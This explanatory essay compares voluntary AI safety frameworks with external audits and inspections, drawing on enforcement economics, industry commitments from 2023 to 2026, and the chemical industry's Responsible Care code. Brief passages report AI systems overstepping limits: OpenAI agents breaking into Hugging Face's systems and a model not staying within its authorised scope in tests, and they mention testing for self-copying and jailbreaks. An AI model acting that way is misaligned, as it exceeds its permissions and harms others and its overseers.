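# Do audits and inspections make AI developers safer than published codes do?

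## Codes, audits and inspections, and how their effects are measured

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many of them publish a safety framework, a document that lists the model capabilities the company regards as dangerous, such as real help with building a biological weapon, and the tests and safeguards it promises to apply when a model gets close to them. Twelve companies had such a document in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Each company writes its own framework and mostly judges for itself whether it has kept to it.

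People disagree about whether published codes are enough. Some want outsiders to check that companies follow them, with access to company records and staff. Others worry about the cost, leaks of sensitive information, and the false comfort that a superficial check can give. Older industries have had similar arguments. Chemical makers wrote a joint code of conduct, clothing brands sent auditors to their suppliers, and governments have long sent inspectors into polluting plants and workplaces, so there is some evidence about the effects of each.

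In practice, the dispute is about what makes a developer keep its written promises under pressure. For example, a developer may have promised to run a certain test before it releases a model, but the test is slow, a competitor has just released something, and nobody outside the company will know if the team cuts the test short.

### The terms

A code of conduct is a published set of promises that a company or an industry makes about its own behaviour. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), a consumer protection law, defines such a code as rules that no law imposes but that traders undertake to follow. A safety framework is a code of conduct for severe risks from AI.

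An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Verification establishes whether a particular claim is true, using evidence that the claimant does not fully control. For example, measuring how well a model writes malicious software is an evaluation, while finding out whether the company ran that measurement before launch, and on the same model that it launched, is verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction, though it also counts the study of a company's organisation as evaluation.

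An audit is a structured check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. Someone outside the company does it, unless it is called an internal audit. A compliance review is an audit against the developer's own safety framework, though Homewood and colleagues avoid the word "audit" here because they associate it with legal duties and more formal procedures. An inspection is an on-site check by people with a legal or contractual right to enter and to see records, systems and staff. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. This role falls between auditing and inspection, because the access can resemble an inspector's but the developer grants it.

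| | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who usually pays | What the checker can see | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct or safety framework alone | The company or its trade association | Only the company | The company | Outsiders see public statements | Embarrassment if the breach comes out; sometimes legal liability |
| Evaluation | Whoever designs the test | The developer or outside testers | The developer, a government or a donor | The model, often only as customers see it | Whatever the developer has promised, such as more safeguards |
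| Verification | The claim itself is the yardstick | Anyone with independent evidence | Varies | Evidence on that one claim | The claim loses its credibility |
| Audit | The company, a standards body or a legislature | An outside firm | Usually the audited company | What the contract allows | A critical report; perhaps a lost certificate or customer |
| Inspection | A legislature, or the parties to a contract | Officials, or inspectors with contractual powers | Taxpayers, or the parties to the contract | The site, records, systems and staff | An order to fix the fault, a fine, closure or lost business |

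These are typical cases, and real schemes mix them. Most of the problems come from two columns, the auditor's funding and the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models saw only what an ordinary user sees, and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Two checks that are both called audits can therefore differ greatly in what they establish, so the same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to grade the confidence that an audit justifies.

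The standard used in a review also matters. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, or whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy, or whether the framework would contain the risk if the company followed it fully. A company can pass a compliance review with a weak framework, and it can make passing easier by weakening the text.

### What can hold a company to its code without a checker

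A company may follow its published code to protect its reputation, since customers, investors or neighbours may punish it for breaking its word. Research on pollution provides evidence of this kind of pressure. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack's (2007) review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes studies linking high toxic emissions to lower asset values, and falls in share prices to lower emissions afterwards. Those investors could react to figures on each firm's toxic releases, but an AI developer's safety framework gives investors much less information. Homewood and colleagues observe that almost everyone except the people who carry out the framework lacks the information to tell whether the company follows it, including customers, governments, competitors and often the company's own board.

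A code can also work through internal discipline. Once a company has written down a threshold, an employee who wants to delay a release can cite it, and managers who care about keeping the promise can build routines around it. Shimshack reports that paper mills with more proactive environmental managers invested in better equipment and more day-to-day oversight. But the same managers are usually responsible for meeting the release date, which weakens this discipline. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

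Companies may also behave well to avoid new legislation. Shimshack found the evidence for this suggestive but not definitive. He also found that regulation was the most important single factor in every study he reviewed that compared it with other influences on environmental behaviour. Several of those studies rely on managers' survey answers, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds, but the findings are consistent.

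Some laws also make companies liable for false statements about the codes they follow. Under the European Union directive, a trader who breaks a code can be guilty of a misleading practice if the trader has advertised being bound by it, the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified", and the breach is of a kind that affects what consumers buy. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* is more directly relevant because it bars a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework. Such liability lets a court act on a voluntary promise, but it also gives lawyers a reason to draft vague promises, and somebody still has to discover that the statement was false.

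That discovery is the main benefit a check adds, but Homewood and colleagues list others. Staff tend to perform better when they expect an audit, an outsider may notice breaches that the company has overlooked, and employees sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told their own management. A developer that can see its rivals keeping their promises also has less reason to break its own. These arguments come from other fields, mostly auditing research, and nobody had tested them on AI developers when the paper appeared.

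### When breaking a promise pays

Economists have a simple model of deliberate rule-breaking, which Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), put into formal terms. Let S be what the company saves by breaking the promise: staff time, computing time, weeks of delay. Let q be the chance that someone checks, d the chance that the check finds the breach, and P the loss to the company if it does, counting fines, lost customers and everything else. Breaking the promise pays when

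S > q × d × P.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, write the same condition as g > pf, where g is the gain, f is the fine, and p is a single probability that covers both q and d. They derive it for a risk-neutral party, which treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $10 million.

In an invented example, a developer can save $20 million by breaking its promise to run a set of tests. The chance of a check is 50% (q = 0.5), a check finds this kind of breach 40% of the time (d = 0.4), and exposure costs the developer $50 million. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $50 million = $10 million, so the developer breaks its promise and gains $10 million on average. If better access for the checkers raises d to 0.9, the expected loss rises to $22.5 million and the developer keeps its promise. The expected loss equals the saving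 when d = 0.8.

More frequent checks of the original quality would not have been enough. With d still at 0.4, even a certain check (q = 1) brings the expected loss only to $20 million, which leaves the company indifferent. This is the basic reason to consider what a checker can see as well as whether a check takes place.

A higher penalty would also work in principle. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the chance of detection is p and the harm is h, the right fine is h/p, so a one-in-five chance of detection calls for a fine of five times the harm. High fines with few checks are then the cheap way to enforce a rule. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a catastrophe would cause more harm than the company is worth, no feasible fine is large enough, and deterrence in the model is too weak. Legislators set even lower limits. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the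 Frontier* (2025), California's penalties reach at most $1 million per violation. One such penalty would not deter the company in the example even if detection were certain; the rest of P would have to come from damage to its reputation, lost business or penalties for many violations.

Several things keep d below 1. Heyes (1994) notes that an inspector may miss a breach, or may find it without enough evidence to support a penalty. In the model of *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, the chance of detection rises with the inspector's effort and falls with the firm's effort to avoid detection. Warning of an inspection also helps the firm. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied restaurants in Las Vegas, where inspectors often visit several in one casino or mall on the same trip. The same restaurants received about 21% more demerits when the inspector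 visited them first than when an earlier stop gave them some time to clean up.

The condition leaves out some reasons for compliance. Many firms comply even where checks are rare and penalties low. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) studied this puzzle in the laboratory and found that participants' compliance responded less sharply to incentives than the theory predicts. Some people keep promises because they think they should. The condition also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although the manager who gains from an early release may not be the person who suffers from the scandal two years later. And it covers only deliberate breaches. If a team forgets a step, a penalty it wasn't thinking about will not prevent the mistake, but an outsider with a checklist might. The inequality is therefore more useful for seeing which of the four quantities a scheme changes than for predicting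 what a particular company will do.

### Why effects are hard to measure

Comparing firms that signed a code with firms that did not can mislead, because firms choose whether to sign. If members of a code average four accidents a year and non-members seven, that may only mean that careful firms had little to change in order to join. Firms with a bad record can also join to repair their image, which makes the code look less effective than it is. Both are examples of selection bias, in which the groups already differed before the code had any effect. Studies of audits and inspections have the same problem, because inspectors often go where they expect trouble, which makes inspected plants look worse than the rest.

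Another problem is that researchers often count violations using records that the inspections themselves create. Suppose factories commit 100 breaches a year and inspectors find 20% of them, recording 20. A new regime doubles the detection rate to 40%, and the factories respond by cutting their breaches to 80. Inspectors now record 32 breaches, a 60% rise, even though actual breaches fell by 20%. Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found a smaller effect of this kind in Florida, where inspectors recorded 11% more restaurant violations once a handheld device reminded them what to look for. Detection can also vary by place. Konisky and Reenock, who studied the US Clean Air Act, argue that pressure from the local community affects whether officers report a noncompliant firm's violations.

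Reporting bias can also make a scheme look more effective than it is. Firms supply much of the data themselves, and a firm that fears punishment can either fix its problems or stop reporting them. Shimshack gives an example from hazardous waste. Where US states spent more on the environment, serious violations fell but record-keeping violations rose, which might mean less pollution or just less self-reporting. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, conclude that enforcement reduces not only violations but also actual emissions, which matter more. Even so, many of the studies in Shimshack's earlier review used discharge or compliance figures that the plants had reported themselves.

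Finally, inspectors affect safety only indirectly. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* gives the example of food inspectors, who neither cook the food nor eat it, so a fall in food poisoning may have many causes besides their work.

### Two study designs that help

To deal with selection, a researcher or agency can randomly choose which plants get the extra inspection. With enough plants, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so any later difference too large to be due to chance is the effect of the inspection.

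Assigning inspections by lottery does not fix bad outcome data. If the only outcome is the number of citations, plants with more inspections may appear to do worse because inspectors looked harder. A good trial therefore also needs an outcome that neither the firm nor the inspection being tested can distort, such as a measurement taken by a separate team.

Assigning inspections by lottery is often not allowed, and the next best method is a before-and-after comparison with a control group. Without a control group, the estimated effect of inspection would include the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as better machinery or a recession. The change in the control group is an estimate of those other effects, and is subtracted from the change in the inspected group. Suppose inspected plants go from 10 injuries a year to 7, while similar plants without an inspection go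 from 9 to 8. The estimated effect is (7 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −2, or two fewer injuries per year. The two groups need not start at the same level, because the subtraction removes any fixed difference between them. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the inspection, which no one can fully confirm. This assumption fails, for instance, if inspectors picked plants straight after an unusually bad year, because those plants would probably have improved anyway.

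Both designs also assume that enforcement against other plants doesn't affect the control group, which may be false. Shimshack describes a study of paper mills in which a fine on one mill deterred other mills in the same state almost as strongly as the one that paid. Economists call this general deterrence. When it occurs, comparing inspected plants with their neighbours understates the effect of inspections.

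Both methods are hard to apply to frontier AI. Twelve companies had safety frameworks in May 2025. If an agency had randomly chosen six of them to audit, the habits of a single company could have changed the result. A control group would be hard to find because the same new laws, rival releases and public scandals affect all of these companies at once. Researchers also have no equivalent of a yearly injury count, since the frameworks mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened. They have to judge instead whether each company kept its promises, and the answer depends on how well someone was able to check.

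## The AI companies' published safety promises, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have made joint safety promises at three public events since 2023, and many have also written their own safety frameworks. Outsiders checking whether the companies keep their promises have mostly had to compare the promises with what the companies later published.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models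 can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Regulators could not enforce the commitments, and experts thought the companies already did most of what they had promised, according to The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023). Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, but Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

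It was also unclear which models the promises covered. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) note that the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Under that wording, a company that always trailed the leaders might never have built a model its promises covered. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

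A year later, the companies' record was patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers for the website AI Lab Watch, gave examples in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but they excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models. The commitments were worded so loosely that these schemes arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

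Transformer also repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week in 2024, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. This is close to the cut-short testing that a published code is supposed to prevent, and it became public because an employee talked to a newspaper.

### How sixteen companies scored

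Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, making 480 judgements in all, and used only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

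The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first place with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Google scored 80%, Meta and Amazon 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme against insider threats. The average for rewarding outside reports of flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The companies' best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, overstates their performance because those that made no audio or image models got most of the points automatically. The seven that did make such models averaged 84%.

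The overall scores depend on how the researchers divided the commitments into indicators. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and model-weight security for only three, so a company that disclosed nothing about it could still score 90%. For anyone mainly worried about the theft of a dangerous model, the 17% is more relevant than the 52%.

The scoring also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%, and the whole team then settled the rest. The team calls this substantial agreement, but about half of all the scores were 1s, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The team blames much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

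A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights very well but not disclose how, since the details could help a thief. The 17% therefore measures disclosure, and actual security could be much better. Scores may also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

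The study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. The original seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better from the start, so the gap may reflect selection bias rather than an effect of signing early. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway.

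For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises under President Trump. Inflection and Scale AI gave the clearest yes, Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and IBM used its reply to argue against mandatory third-party audits. A company's willingness to repeat a promise seems to be a poor guide to its published record, since Inflection and Scale AI had each scored 37%, while Anthropic and Microsoft were two of the three top-scoring companies.

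### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to more specific promises brokered by the British and South Korean governments. Some of them, such as xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had not joined the White House commitments, and more organisations had signed up by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below that point. If a company could not stay below it, the UK government announced, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

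This improved on 2023 in one respect, which is that anyone can check whether a company published a document by a certain date. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with frameworks in May 2025, so at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had none months after the deadline. The rest of the promise is much harder to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies did agree to take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".

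At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to outside testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example of how these documents work. The company tests each new model for dangerous abilities in a few areas, such as biology and hacking, and compares the results with two thresholds. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, also needs them during development. The framework therefore restricts OpenAI little until a model reaches High, when the company may have to delay its most valuable product.

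### Late reports and rewritten promises

In 2025 several developers fell behind on their promise to publish a safety report, usually called a model card or system card, with each new model. Outsiders can easily check whether developers keep this promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July but didn't publish a model card until August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said at the time that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published any results.

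Google's and OpenAI's explanations may well have been sincere, but Google's depends on the definition of "experimental" and OpenAI's on the definition of "frontier". In both cases, the company that owed the report applied the definition.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, one company's restrictions protect fewer people. The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

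In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge it had made in 2023 to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

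Both revisions have some merit. The companies made them publicly, which is better than quietly ignoring the old text, and a promise that a company doesn't intend to keep is worth little anyway. If a pause by one developer would only let a more reckless one take its place, keeping the old promise might do harm.

But competition was the main reason to want a binding promise. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause at little risk, so it needs a binding promise less. A pledge that lapses when rivals are close stops applying when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If rivals would respond to a pause by slowing down too, or if governments would step in, the old pledge was valuable; if rivals would just keep going, Anthropic's argument has merit. Nobody has good evidence on this, since no leading developer had tested the pledge by pausing alone for long. The new conditions are also hard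 for outsiders to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic judge for themselves whether a rival's safeguards are comparable or a lead is significant.

A company can rewrite a voluntary promise instead of keeping it or risking a penalty for breaking it. The change may bring some bad press, but it leaves no breach for an auditor to find.

### Did a framework ever stop a release?

The best candidates come from OpenAI in 2026. On 1 September, it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model in stages. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use the model's full cybersecurity abilities. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'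 AI development*, 2026). The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

Both decisions presumably cost OpenAI money. The case for crediting the framework is stronger for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had written down the threshold before the model existed, tested the model against it, announced that the model had crossed it, and applied the kind of restrictions the framework requires.

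However, OpenAI had other reasons for caution. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A company in that position might well restrict a model that was unusually good at hacking even without a framework. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to attribute to its 2025 framework, because the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and this model's reported fault was in how it behaved.

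OpenAI already had a first version of its framework in 2024, when it reportedly rushed GPT-4o's tests, but no comparable incident had put the company under scrutiny. This suggests that scrutiny mattered more than the document, although two episodes prove very little and GPT-4o was far less dangerous than GPT-6 Astra. Internal records, which outsiders can't see, would be better evidence. If they showed that Astra's release plan changed soon after the test results came in, and that the people who changed it cited the threshold, the framework probably contributed to the change.

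### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI halted that rollout, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft was one of the three top scorers on the 2023 commitments.

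The text fills one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
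3. An independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives the reports.

No statute backs the accord, and Baker Botts finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". A company that ignores the accord would mainly damage its reputation, though the FTC is looking for deceptive practices and could act if the company advertised an audit that never took place.

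As in 2023, the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The external auditor and the board committee are still a step forward, because the accord at least makes someone responsible for checking. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the text leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to include the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method.

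CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by that second date to review compliance. The deadlines make the accord easier to check, but their order is odd, because the auditors may start work a month before the companies finish writing the standards to audit against. If the auditors help to write those standards, they will be judging their own work, which is the sort of conflict that Desai warns about.

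The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. These would make it harder for one company to gain an edge by weakening its own rules, the worry that prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to revise theirs. But competitors that agree on how carefully to proceed may break competition law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

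### What a scorecard can and cannot see

Several outside groups now grade AI developers, using different sources of evidence. Wang and colleagues relied on published documents. MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original White House signatories in 2024, and six answered. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses both public documents and a questionnaire for its *AI Safety Index*, and asks a panel of experts to assign the grades. A questionnaire can reveal facts that a company has not published, but companies can decline to answer, and the graders usually cannot check the answers.

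Scorecards work best for grading the content of a safety framework, because the text is public. A grader can see whether the thresholds are specific, whether the company has promised to do anything when a model crosses one, and what changed between versions. For example, anyone who compares both versions of Anthropic's policy can see that the pledge to pause is gone. Outsiders can also compare a model's release date with the date of its safety report.

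Graders mostly can't check whether developers comply. A grader can read in a system card that a developer tested whether a model would help with bioweapons, but can't tell how hard the testers tried or whether a manager overruled them. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, similarly complained to Transformer that companies said they had done red-teaming, but outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the testers had looked for.

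A scorecard can also change what companies publish without changing what they do. A developer that wants a better grade on weight security can write a page about the security it already has. Such disclosure is useful to readers, and Wang and colleagues want companies to publish more in a form that others can verify. But if the average rose from 17% to 50% next year, nobody outside the companies could tell how much of the rise came from better security rather than fuller disclosure.

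The accord will create the same difficulty in 2027. Outsiders should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor and whether its board committee has met. But the auditors will report their findings to that committee, and the public will learn about them only if the company publishes them or somebody leaks them.

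## Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt every chemical company's reputation, because most people didn't distinguish one company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. A careful company could do little to protect its reputation alone, since an accident at a careless rival would damage it anyway.

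The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), therefore adopted a joint code of conduct called Responsible Care in October 1989. It required all its members, about 180 firms by the late 1990s, to sign. The association wanted to improve public opinion of the industry by improving safety and pollution control. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, adds that it also wanted to prevent further regulation. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the code, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

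### What members promised, and who checked

Members accepted ten principles and six detailed codes, which covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and the use of products after sale. The codes listed over 100 management practices. They specified procedures but let companies decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

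Each year, each member company's chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. From 1994 members could ask for an outside team to verify their management systems, but the team would check, for example, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, not whether the plan worked. At first there was no deadline, and only the consultant who added up the results knew how any one member was doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow members to a committee, which urged them to do more.

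The association's policy was to remove members that persistently broke the code, but it said it had never expelled one. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Besides any timidity, the association was constrained by competition law, which limits the penalties that rival companies can impose on each other.

### Members' emissions compared with other firms'

Since 1987 US factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures in its Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 of 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms took part in Responsible Care, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

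The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally release each year. A facility's score was positive if it released more than this and negative if it released less. Each firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

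After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than comparable non-members, by 0.045 points a year. That gap is small next to the typical spread between firms (a standard deviation of 0.8) but too large to attribute to chance. It is also a little surprising, because members started out dirtier and dirty firms generally improved faster.

King and Lenox also compared how quickly firms were cutting total emissions before and after the code began. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. This difference of about 9 points may overstate how much the code slowed members' reductions. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to non-members, which would have helped push them to cut emissions faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so anyone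 who looked only at members' progress could have thought the code was a success.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, to remove any fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test has little power, because only the few firms that joined or left during the period contribute to it. The size data were also poor. King and Lenox partly reconstructed each facility's size from the yearly change in output it reported to the EPA, and some plants apparently didn't know how to fill in the form. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, notes that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

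### Which firms joined

Responsible Care's members in 1990 tended to be larger and better known than other chemical firms. They also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry, and they released more pollution than was normal for their size and branch. King and Lenox see this as adverse selection, in which bad performers join a scheme that can't keep them out so that they look like good ones. Signing a code may help a polluter in court or with its neighbours, and it requires little of the firm if nobody checks.

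But these figures don't show that the code attracted polluters. The association had existed for over a century, and most of its members in 1990 had joined for other reasons and stayed when Responsible Care became compulsory. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but the difference was about half as large and only just statistically significant. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the association and no flight of clean ones. So a code without sanctions can attract poor performers, but most of the many poor performers in this association were probably members before the code was introduced.

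Sanctions should change who joins, because a firm that expects to be caught and expelled gains little by signing. *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) examined this by comparing four trade associations' programmes. Nash's account of Responsible Care hints at such an effect. After the board started to press slow members, some of them reportedly resigned. If so, even mild pressure made membership less attractive to firms that weren't keeping their promises. Resignations also limit what a trade association can do, because a firm that leaves can keep polluting and stops paying dues.

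### Two later studies, on pollution and on accidents

In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of Responsible Care that seem to contradict each other. Both cover 1988 to 2001, before the association required outside certification. Both use an instrument to try to correct for selection bias. An instrument is a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other effect on the outcome, so researchers can compare plants that are inside or outside the code for reasons unrelated to their own performance.

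For pollution, one set of instruments came from a firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to make some of the promised cuts. If Dow joins, the code also covers its plant in Louisiana, although nothing about Louisiana led to the decision. The method fails if the New Jersey clean-up also teaches Dow how to pollute less in Louisiana. Many firms have only one plant, so the researchers also used whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed, and how common membership was in its branch of the industry. Early membership is harder to defend as an instrument, because firms that join trade associations may differ from others in ways that affect pollution.

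*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel about four years of progress. An earlier draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, estimated effects ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The size of the increase therefore seems to depend a good deal on the data and the method. Neither version found evidence of a substantial reduction, and neither did King and Lenox.

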